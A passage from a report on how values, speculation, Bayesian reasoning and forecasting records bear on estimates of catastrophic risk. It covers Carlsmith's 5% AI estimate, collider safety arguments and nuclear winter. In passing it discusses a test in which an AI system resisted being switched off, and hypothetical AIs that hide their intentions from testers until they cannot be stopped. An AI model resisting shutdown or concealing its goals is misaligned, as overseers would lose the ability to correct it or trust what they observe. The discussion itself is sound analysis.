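Douglas holds that values may help determine how much evidence a scientist demands and which errors the scientist takes more care to avoid, but may not replace evidence or justify ignoring it. A pathologist may count doubtful slides as cancer because missing a carcinogen would be worse than a false alarm, but may not count clearly healthy tissue as cancer just because they think the chemical ought to be banned. In an extreme case of the forbidden kind, the Soviet state imprisoned the biologist Nikolai Vavilov until his death because his genetics did not match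 its ideology.

The line between the two roles is not always clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scientist who thinks it would be harmful to accept a hypothesis wrongly, and so picks a statistical model that is likely to count against it. This might be reasonable caution or reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance. The debunking argument suggests that if strong enough data could still have led the scientist to accept the hypothesis, the values only raised the standard of evidence, and otherwise they replaced the evidence.

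Some philosophers still defend the value-free ideal. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can largely avoid value judgments by expressing their uncertainty carefully, on a scale that runs from qualitative expert opinion to precise probabilities. A cautious statement carries little inductive risk. Someone who says that the chance of an AI catastrophe probably lies between 0.1% and 50% is less likely to be wrong than someone who says it is 5%, and so has less need to consider the consequences of being wrong. Betz's proposal does not cover choices at earlier stages, such as how to classify the slides, and a very wide range does little to help anyone who has to decide. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because a public decision differs from a private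 one.

Trying to keep values out of research is useful even if nobody can fully succeed. Scientists have no general theory of which values improve research and which corrupt it, so a scientist who tries to keep them all out will at least avoid the worst abuses. Douglas would rather scientists state their values, so that others can see whether a dispute is about the data or about which error is worse.

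### Values in the definition

Some value judgments concern what a word covers, and these affect a risk estimate without altering any forecast. Cairns discusses an example from the 2009 swine flu outbreak in *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*. In 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) had described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". It dropped that phrase in May 2009 and declared swine flu a pandemic in June. The disease turned out to be mild overall. The WHO said it had changed only a description, but Cairns accepts the Council of Europe's view that it had redefined the word. The same outbreak could count as a pandemic under the new wording but not under the old, even with no change in the evidence about the virus.

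Cairns compares choosing a definition to making a law, and assessing the evidence to applying that law in court. He suggests that the public may need a say only in the definition. This comparison helps answer Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the founding definitions of existential risk express one group's values. Someone can reject a definition under which a billion years of sustainable life without major technological progress is a catastrophe, and still accept the same researcher's forecast of how likely that future is. The definition would discredit the result only if the researcher concealed it, or if readers took the number as an estimate of something else, as journalists did with Ord's one-in-six figure.

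### Criticism by other people

Douglas's rule is hard for individuals to follow, because people often cannot tell whether a wish has influenced them. The philosopher Helen Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she considers a community objective to the extent that criticism can change what its members believe. Such a community needs recognised places for criticism, such as peer review, and shared standards for judging theories. It must also give qualified members equal intellectual authority and change its practice over time in response to criticism.

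Existential risk studies has a mixed record on these conditions. Its researchers argue constantly and in public. But if the fear of offending funders that Cremer described is common, criticism is harder to publish than it should be, and donors have more authority than their knowledge justifies. Shared standards are also incomplete, since the two camps that debated AI in 2023 disagreed about how much weight to give long theoretical arguments.

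Longino's account does not settle who counts as qualified, which matters a great deal when nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. A more open community also does not necessarily arrive at truer theories. A field's conclusions may be right even if it fails some of her conditions, but outsiders have less reason to rely on its members to find one another's mistakes.

### Is speculation a fault?

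An estimate can be free of wishful thinking and still be speculative. In a book about speculation in science (reviewed in Schindler, *Speculation*, and Haufe, 2019, *Speculation*), the philosopher Peter Achinstein says that people speculate when they introduce an assumption to explain or predict something without knowing of any evidence for it. He rejects three common rules about when scientists may speculate. Newton said that he did not invent hypotheses, but he did not follow this rule himself. William Whewell and Karl Popper allowed speculation as long as scientists then tested it, but this leaves open how soon the test must come, which matters for a danger that people hope to prevent before anyone observes it. Paul Feyerabend, as Achinstein reads him, allowed speculation without limits.

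Achinstein would judge a speculation by the aims and knowledge of the people involved. Schindler finds this disappointingly vague, and Haufe thinks Achinstein's book leaves its most interesting ideas undeveloped. Achinstein's definition of speculation also depends heavily on what counts as evidence. On a weak view, anything that makes a hypothesis more probable is evidence for it, so a single laboratory test in which an AI system resisted being switched off might mean that "AI will cause human extinction" is no longer a speculation. On Achinstein's stricter view, evidence must make it more likely than not that an explanation connects the hypothesis and the evidence. The same claim would then remain a speculation for anyone who gives it a 5% chance. Since the label can change while the probability stays at 5%, it is a poor guide to how worried to be.

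In *Science & Speculation*, Currie (2021) calls a hypothesis speculative when people put it forward because it may be productive, for example by suggesting experiments, showing that something is possible or linking separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose a group of animals disappears from the fossil record just as grassland replaces forest. The guess that the animals could not adapt connects the two facts and gives palaeontologists a reason to check whether the animals ate leaves or grass. The guess can be useful before anyone has direct evidence for it, and even if it turns out to be false.

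Currie objects to such a hypothesis when a researcher presents it as well supported. It can also fail at its purpose by merely repeating what people already think. One of his examples is a museum display of a *Tyrannosaurus* fighting a *Triceratops*, which a critic said reflected the public's taste for duels more than any evidence that the animals fought. Machine uprisings are a similarly familiar story, so researchers should check whether a scenario seems likely to them only because they have often seen it in fiction.

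In earlier work with Kim Sterelny, Currie called speculation idle when it cannot guide further inquiry. By this test, some AI scenarios do better than others. The idea that AI systems will try to avoid being switched off suggests experiments on existing systems, and the 2023 participants chose a question of this kind as one of their best cruxes. A scenario in which a future AI hides every sign of its intentions until nobody can stop it gives researchers much less to look for. A confident probability for the second scenario is therefore harder to justify, although being hard to investigate doesn't make it less likely.

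### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith's estimate involves nearly all of these kinds of judgment. He chose AI as his subject, 2070 as his deadline and a definition of catastrophe. These choices settled which question he was answering, so they do not count against his answer.

The value judgment in Carlsmith's last step has a small effect. The first five steps multiply to 5.4%, and the sixth lowers the result to 5.1%. A reader who thinks that permanently disempowering humanity would be catastrophic in only half of all cases will get 2.7%. Carlsmith combines this value judgment with a forecast, but he does so openly, so readers can separate the two.

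The factual steps are more vulnerable. In one, he gives a 40% probability that AI which does not seek power will be much harder to build. If he reached this figure by weighing what he knew about how engineers train AI, he used judgment to summarise incomplete evidence, much as a pathologist does with an ambiguous slide. If he had raised it to 80% to make readers take the danger seriously, he would have doubled the final result to about 10% because of a value rather than evidence. Nothing suggests that he did this. He explains each step, so a reader who finds his reasons for the 40% weak can substitute 10% and get a final result of 1.3%.

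His estimate of the risk moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, which is a serious problem because his mood does not depend on whether AI is dangerous. A debunking argument therefore succeeds against anyone who relies on the difference between 3% and 6%. But it doesn't undermine the claim that the risk is at least 1%, because he believed that in every mood he reported.

Carlsmith's social circle could have biased his estimates more than his moods did. If years of conversation with worried people raised all his numbers, he could not have detected the effect by comparing his estimates from different days, because it would have been present every day. He also recast the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because the same bias could have affected both versions. Douglas points out that agreement between independent methods is a good sign of objectivity, but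 Carlsmith supplied the numbers for both versions. To check for this bias, people outside his circle would have to examine his reasons.

### What "all science is subjective" proves

The usual reply to Cremer and Kemp refutes only the claim that personal judgment by itself discredits an estimate, a claim they do not make. It doesn't show that an estimate is sound, since astrologers also use personal judgment and could defend a horoscope the same way. The best philosophical support for the reply is also narrower than it may seem. Rudner showed that values help determine how much evidence is enough, which is different from determining how probable an event is. Douglas allowed values to influence how scientists read doubtful evidence, but the pathologists in her example had slides to examine. Neither argument justifies basing a probability on a researcher's preferences when evidence is lacking.

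Someone who defends a 5% estimate has to explain what supports it. A critic who wants to dismiss the estimate has to show that its author would have reached much the same number whatever the evidence had been. Pointing out that the author is worried, hopeful or well paid is not enough.

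## Can evidence correct personal judgment when the catastrophe has never happened?

Two honest people can know the same facts about AI and still put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and 20%, because they started from different beliefs. In many fields this hardly matters, since evidence eventually outweighs whatever people believed at the start. The usual account of how this happens uses Bayes' theorem. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking a new piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

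new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of an HIV test that comes back positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected ones. A positive result is therefore about 20 times as likely if the patient is infected. If the patient belongs to a group in which 10% of people are infected, the result raises the probability of infection to 69%. If only 0.1% of the group are infected, it raises the probability to 2%, and the doctor should order a better test before worrying the patient much.

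### How evidence outweighs a prior

*The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism* (Titelbaum, 2022) describes two investigators, Fiona and Grace, who have an urn of ten balls, some black and some white. Fiona expects mostly white balls and Grace expects mostly black. They draw one ball at a time and put it back before drawing again. After two black and two white draws, both think an even split is more likely than they did before, so their opinions have moved closer together.

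The effect builds up quickly. Two black and two white draws are about 2.4 times as probable from an urn with five black balls as from one with two. A hundred draws, half of them black, are about 5 billion times as probable. Even if Fiona had begun a million times more confident in two black balls than in five, after those hundred draws she would favour five by about 5,000 to 1. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that in cases like this, with probability 1, the difference between the investigators' probabilities shrinks towards zero as the draws continue.

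David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem in 1962. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, state it for people who watch the same endless series of zeros and ones. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything that might happen in the series. If Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero, then

the largest difference between P(E | data) and Q(E | data), over all events E,

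tends to zero as the data accumulate, with probability 1 according to Q. The theorem also requires both people to follow a standard rule for adding up the probabilities of infinitely many separate events. If Q describes how the world really works, the result means that P's forecasts eventually become accurate. The condition is then that P must not have ruled out anything that could really happen. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair will go on believing it after a thousand heads in a row.

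*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) presents such theorems as an answer to the charge that Bayesian reasoning is subjective, since agreement between people is arguably the best substitute for objectivity. But their guarantee holds only in the long run, and for the more general theorems nobody can say in advance how long that is. Savage himself pointed out that for any fixed programme of observations, however large, some pairs of quite moderate opinions can't be expected to converge. Titelbaum adds that "with probability 1" has a weaker meaning in the more general results than in the urn example. They show that a person should be certain of reaching the truth, but they don't prove that the person will reach it.

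People can also draw from the urn as many times as they want, whereas human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it. They can directly observe only that it hasn't happened yet, which is weak evidence about the risk. If someone gives extinction a 20% chance over the next 75 years and thinks it equally likely in each year, ten years without it would lower the estimate only to about 18%. Correcting the estimate faster requires indirect evidence, such as the behaviour of AI systems that have not killed anyone.

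### From 0.1% and 20%

Suppose one researcher gives an AI catastrophe a prior of 0.1% and another gives it 20%, roughly where the two camps that debated AI in 2023 ended up. Both see the same evidence and agree that its likelihood ratio is 10. The more worried researcher starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 10 raises the odds to 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 71%. The same steps raise the other researcher's probability from 0.1% to about 1%.

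| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Researcher who began at 0.1% | Researcher who began at 20% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (reassuring) | 0.01% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (uninformative) | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1% | 71% | 70 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.6% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99.996% | 1 |

Moderately alarming evidence widens the gap between the two people in percentage points, although both respond to it correctly. An outsider who saw the gap grow from 20 points to 70 might conclude that one of them was ignoring the evidence. *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures* (2023) proves a similar result for a family of statistical models. In these models, even two people who start with the same best guess can move apart on limited data if one holds the guess more firmly, but further data then bring them together.

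Evidence multiplies both researchers' odds by the same number, so the more worried researcher's odds stay 250 times as high in every row. Their probabilities converge only because both approach 100% or both approach zero. Reassuring evidence with a ratio of 1/10 leaves them 2.4 percentage points apart, but they would still give opposite advice to a government that wants to act on any risk above 1%.

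A likelihood ratio of 1,000 is hard to reach. Three findings with a ratio of 10 each would be enough, but only if they were independent. If three laboratories tested the same AI model for the same behaviour, the combined ratio would be much lower, because the later results would mostly repeat the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that priors matter most when the evidence is weak, as it is for extinction through AI. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks a prior needs a basis in observed frequencies or in a well-tested theory, as when a geneticist says that a child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting a certain pair of gene variants. Titelbaum, who quotes him, replies that a prior without such a basis need not be arbitrary. It can reflect, for example, a considered preference for simple theories or the way a whole discipline reasons. The two camps of 2023 began from priors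 of this kind. Both could give reasons for their priors, but neither had a rule for turning those reasons into a number.

### When people read the evidence differently

The two researchers in the table agreed about what the evidence meant. Researchers in ordinary science can often agree on this because the hypothesis itself determines how probable each result is. For example, if five of the ten balls in an urn are black, a random draw has a 50% chance of being black, regardless of what anyone hopes.

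It is harder to say how probable a result would be if a hypothesis were false than if it were true. Titelbaum gives the example of general relativity. The theory makes precise predictions, but "general relativity is false" predicts nothing in particular because it covers every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is vague, and so is its denial. The claim covers many kinds of disaster, and the denial covers futures in which AI stays weak, engineers make it safe, or governments ban it. To give a likelihood ratio for a laboratory result, a researcher has to decide how much weight each of these futures deserves, which is also a personal judgment.

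Suppose that an AI system resists being switched off in a test, and two researchers correctly use Bayes' theorem to update their probability of a catastrophe. One starts at 20%, thinks the result is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and moves to 71%. The other starts at 0.1% and stays there, because they think the testers more or less provoked the behaviour, which makes the result equally probable either way.

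More tests need not help. Imagine that Anna and Ben both begin at 20%. Anna expects dangerous AI to misbehave in 60% of tests and harmless AI in 20%. Ben expects the reverse, because he thinks a truly dangerous system would hide its intentions while a clumsy, harmless one would often slip. They run ten tests and see misbehaviour in six. Anna's likelihood ratio is

3⁶ × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 46,

since each failure is three times as probable on her view if the AI is dangerous, and each clean result half as probable. She moves to 92%. Ben's ratio is 1/46, and he moves to about 0.5%. Another hundred tests with the same failure rate would make both of them almost certain, in opposite directions. They would also agree perfectly about how often the next test would show misbehaviour, which is the kind of agreement that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem promises.

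Anna and Ben are an extreme case, but people with less stubborn views can have the same problem. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) consider people who are slightly unsure how often each signal appears in each state of the world. They show that in any standard model where people are certain to agree eventually, an arbitrarily small amount of this uncertainty can leave them with substantially different beliefs, even after unlimited shared data. Each person is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

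One of their examples is a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites looks like proof, but if inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would begin to suspect their instruments. Finding residue can therefore count for a conclusion at first and against it later, and two people may change their minds at different points. Only some kinds of doubt have this effect. In one standard example, agreement breaks down if people assign a fair amount of probability to signal frequencies far from the ones they expect, but survives if that probability falls very fast with distance from the expected frequencies. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that opinions can stay close for a long time before they separate, so a period of growing agreement does not prove that people have settled the question.

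This result weakens the hope that time alone will correct personal judgments about AI, but it doesn't show that people must keep disagreeing. If Anna and Ben write down in advance what each expects from a test, they can at least see that they disagree about whether dangerous systems hide, and look for an experiment to test that.

### Can a track record expose exaggeration?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that outsiders who can't judge the arguments about extinction can't rely on forecasters' track records instead. Skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. For example, an excellent record on elections wouldn't make someone's prediction that aliens will land within a year credible. Forecasts about the distant future also take too long to check.

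Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with rare events using two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. The logarithmic score gives each forecaster the logarithm of the probability they put on what happened, so a confident mistake is penalised heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that an outsider using this score would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each for a 95% chance that F scores better. With the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the number is on the order of a trillion.

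The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there F's advantage is tiny. If ε is G's lowest forecast, F's average advantage over all questions is proportional to ε², while luck varies the scores by a fixed amount per question. The number of questions needed to distinguish F's advantage from luck therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million for ε = 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic exaggeration of very small risks is undetectable.

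That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. Most of the luck comes from which events surprise which forecaster. If both answer the same questions, a surprise on any question where they agree changes both scores equally and cancels out when the scores are compared. Scientists already test earthquake models this way, dividing a region into small cells of place, time and magnitude and comparing the models' probabilities for the same cells. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give formulas for the average and the spread of the difference between two forecasters' scores.

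The following calculation, which applies those formulas to F and G, is this report's own. Suppose that both answer the same independent questions, and that the true probability p of each event lies somewhere between 0 and 1%, with all values equally likely. F reports p and G reports 1%. The difference between F's score and G's is

ln[(1 − p) ÷ 0.99] if the event does not happen,  
ln(p ÷ 0.01) if it does.

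For an event with a true probability of 0.5%, F gains about 0.005 when nothing happens and loses about 0.69 when the event occurs. Weighted by how often each occurs, this gives F an average gain of 0.0015. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1%, the gain is 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.0503. After N questions F's expected lead is 0.0025 × N, and the standard deviation of that lead is 0.0503 × √N. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the expected lead has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation, so

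N = (1.645 × 0.0503 ÷ 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100.

The estimate of 1,100 questions assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true because just five or six of the 1,100 events would happen. A more exact calculation gives nearly 1,400. The Brier score also requires roughly a thousand questions. If the shared questions covered the whole range from 0 to 1, as in the original thought experiment, only one in a hundred would fall below 1%, and the outsider would need well over 100,000 questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million is a scaling estimate that leaves out constant factors. With those included, their set-up requires about two billion questions, so sharing the questions and choosing rare events reduces the number needed by a factor of more than a million.

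Larger exaggerations can be detected sooner. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 300 events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. The forecaster's estimates gave that outcome a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, while an accurate rival's gave it nearly 100%, so the record would favour the rival by about 20 to 1.

A test of this kind must score all the forecasts, including those for periods when no disaster occurred. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that people tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster, which rewards anyone who always predicts one. Shortly before an earthquake devastated the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, the estimated chance of a strong earthquake nearby was about 1 in 1,000. Judged on that event alone, a forecaster who had announced an earthquake every week for years would look better than the seismologists.

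So we can in principle detect whether someone exaggerates the probability of rare events, but few people have a record that would reveal it. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have often preferred questions whose answers are neither nearly certain nor very improbable. Asking the same people a thousand independent questions about rare events would be a large but not unreasonable project. Forecasters could also bluff. Pomatto and colleagues prove that one can in theory design a test that honest experts expect to pass and that can catch any bluffer, provided experts may announce only opinions that would converge as the experts saw the same data.

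Narayanan and Kapoor's point about elections and aliens still holds. Someone might estimate the risk of earthquakes, bank failures and plane crashes perfectly and still exaggerate the risk from AI, because the habit of mind behind the error may be specific to AI. A good record on rare events would be some evidence that the person is generally careful with small probabilities, but it could not show that they understood machines more capable than people.

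Some tournaments reward forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, so they can be scored without waiting for an outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method, called reciprocal scoring, has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. It works if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Where there is little evidence to study, the easiest way is to copy the median from the last tournament, so estimates of extinction risk might converge even if no one has learned anything about the risk.

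### Warning signs

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She thinks the exact spread of doom estimates matters less than the precursors they help identify, which are events that would make a catastrophe more likely or show that one was coming. If people say beforehand how they would respond to such events, their forecasts become informative long before anyone can check the final one.

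Her example is a cyberattack that uses AI and shuts down the American power grid for a day. You put the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of such an attack at 1%, while she puts them at 10% and 80%. After the attack happens, you raise your estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand, and she raises hers to 10.2%. Your estimate changes much more than hers because you thought the attack was much less likely.

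The idea is sound, but your numbers are inconsistent. The probability of a catastrophe cannot be smaller than the probability that the attack happens and a catastrophe follows:

P(catastrophe) ≥ P(attack) × P(catastrophe, given the attack).

If the left side is one in a million and the attack has a 1% chance, the last term can be at most one in ten thousand, and it reaches that figure only if you thought a catastrophe was impossible without the attack. Someone whose estimate would rise to one in a thousand after the attack must have started at one in 100,000 or higher, whether they knew it or not. Hickman describes the change as tenfold, but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold change. A tenfold change, to one in 100,000, would be consistent. Her own figures are also consistent, and imply that she would lower her estimate from 10% to 9.2% if no such attack happened.

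The repaired example still supports her argument, but it also shows how little one precursor can narrow a disagreement. Seeing an event happen can multiply someone's estimate of the catastrophe's probability by at most 100 if they had given the event a 1% chance, and by at most 1.25 if they had given it 80%. Your estimate and Hickman's began 100,000-fold apart, and after a tenfold change in yours they are still about 10,000-fold apart. The cruxes that the 2023 participants found were similarly weak.

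Asking for such conditional forecasts is useful even if nobody changes their mind, because the inequality exposes estimates that contradict one another without needing any data on extinction. Someone who puts the risk at "one in a million" but admits that a plausible headline would make them seriously worried has learned that one in a million was not their real opinion.

Precursors can fail as evidence in other ways. People may draw opposite conclusions from the same precursor, as Anna and Ben did. An attack might show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. And an AI that hid its intentions would give no warning.

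Hickman also wants to track who is repeatedly wrong about short-term developments in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of such developments because AI milestones are neither unique nor rare. They warn, however, that a milestone defined by exam results may mean little in practice. Someone who is constantly surprised by AI progress probably doesn't understand well how it works. But the two camps of 2023 disagreed only slightly about the next few years, so a record of short-term forecasts would have done little to decide between them.

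### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Physicists who assess a possible disaster at a particle accelerator have tested theories, careful models and almost no personal feelings in their calculations. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that judgment still enters when the calculated risk is very small. A report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the disaster and A for the argument's being sound. Then

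P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Retraction rates suggest that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% given the theory, and the calculation 99.9%, the whole argument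 has about a 98.8% chance of being sound. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory lacked radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

Particle colliders are the main example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, some people feared it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without visible harm. One influential analysis used this to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about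 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. They corrected for this and estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. Ord and colleagues treat the episode as a warning that experts can miss a serious gap. It equally shows that an argument for safety can have a gap even when there is no danger.

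Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for this, but Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main safety analysis, gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference. The formula makes such a number almost irrelevant, because nobody can be sure enough of any argument to put the chance of a flaw anywhere near that low.

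Ord and colleagues worked out what the LHC's defenders would have to believe. The world then had 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, the probability of disaster had to be below

1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 in 10 million.

If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought this too bold to assume without further argument, and wanted more work done before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

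But 0.15% is not obviously bold. The disaster would require black holes to form at the collider, last and grow quickly, and a mistake in a safety report does not make those things likely. A reader who put their combined chance at one in a million would get 0.65 expected deaths, while one who put it at one in a thousand would get 650. No measurement shows which reader is right. The safety analysis also had partial protection against error because it made three arguments. First, black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they did not, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays and their effects would already be visible. Third, even if that was wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The reassurance fails only if all three arguments fail, although they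 share some physics and so are not fully independent.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid every action. Dropping a pencil could destroy the world if physics is badly enough mistaken, but where no plausible mechanism exists, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper and conclude that even if their argument has a 90% chance of being wrong, a reader should raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in 10 million. Extra doubt raises very low estimates, lowers very high ones, and leaves moderate ones roughly unchanged.

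Applied to AI, the formula therefore changes confident low estimates far more than it changes Carlsmith's 5%. If his argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk is 4.6%. Someone else might argue that the risk is one in a million but admit a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk is 5% when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the original figure. If it is only 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 500,000. The choice between 5% and 1 in 10,000 is again a personal judgment about a catastrophe that has never happened, and it changes the overall risk by a factor of 250.

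## What happened when speculative assumptions were later tested?

Researchers can't test a claim about human extinction directly, but they can often test some of its assumptions. They have done this for nuclear winter over four decades, and more recently for extreme climate change and AI. In each case, critics complained that people were taking implausible or unverified scenarios too seriously, and later evidence shows how much of this criticism was right.

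### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* on the climate after a nuclear war. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to bring temperatures inside the northern continents far below freezing, even in summer. In a companion paper, a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction. Nobody had ever seen city fires cool the planet, so the cooling estimate depended on a chain of assumptions about how many warheads would explode over cities, how much would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, how high it would rise and how the climate would respond.

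The authors also had a political cause. Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine, weeks before the paper appeared, and he argued for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. In a 1986 essay in *The National Interest*, Russell Seitz, then at Harvard, accused the group of letting politics drive the science and mocked its model for treating the Earth as a dry, featureless ball. The novelist Michael Crichton made a similar accusation in a 2003 lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He argued that nobody could know the numbers that went into the calculation, so the result was guesswork in the service of a political campaign. Cremer and Kemp make a milder version of this argument about AI, that when the inputs are unknown, the wishes of the people who supply them can shape the result.

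Seitz was right that the model was crude. It followed a single column of air and left out the oceans, which store heat and slow the cooling of nearby land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a three-dimensional model gave much milder cooling, closer to an autumn than a winter. They had published worrying results two years earlier, so this correction came from scientists who took the danger seriously.

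The 1983 model also erred in the other direction, because its smoke cleared too soon. In newer models, sunlight heats the soot, and the warmed air carries it up to the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. It can stay there for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested. Canadian forest fires provided a test of part of this mechanism in 2017, when satellites tracked smoke that rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months as the sun warmed it. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe et al., 2019) simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere with two climate models. In both, the Earth's surface cooled by more than 8 °C on average. Soot particles could grow in the newer model, which made them fall out sooner,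 but the effects on the climate were no weaker.

These simulations begin with the soot already in the air. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists simulations of a smaller war, such as one between India and Pakistan, that start with 5 million tonnes. The four earliest, published between 2007 and 2014, used different models, but all released the same amount of soot on 15 May and none modelled particles sticking together. The list cites two papers led by Toon, who also co-wrote the 1983 paper, to justify that amount. Agreement among the models would be good evidence of what 5 million tonnes of soot would do, but it couldn't show that a war would put that much in the air.

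In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the fires that a war between India and Pakistan would cause and found that most of the soot would stay too low to have much effect on the global climate. Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers and a colleague objected that the team had modelled a suburban area near Atlanta, with far less to burn than a dense Asian city. Questioning the motives of the weapons laboratory, or of the people who have warned of nuclear winter for decades, would not help determine how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate.

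Past fires provide only a weak test of the nuclear winter theory. Between February and August 1945, American air raids burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities, but the records of smoke, sunlight and temperature are too uncertain to show whether the world cooled. In 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait, Sagan warned that the smoke might disturb the climate of much of Asia. The smoke darkened the Persian Gulf, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Sagan later admitted his mistake. Because scattered oil wells burn differently from a city, his error is stronger evidence against his judgment than against the theory.

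The National Academies did no modelling of their own. Their committee judged scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust", but found that scientists understood much less about how wars would unfold, how modern cities would burn and how societies would react. Nobody has good data on how much fuel a city contains, and how rain removes soot remains a major unknown. The committee also considered some old assumptions about the war out of date. Many earlier studies assumed that tens of thousands of powerful warheads would explode, whereas the largest of the committee's four scenarios has 2,000. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*, the committee wanted researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

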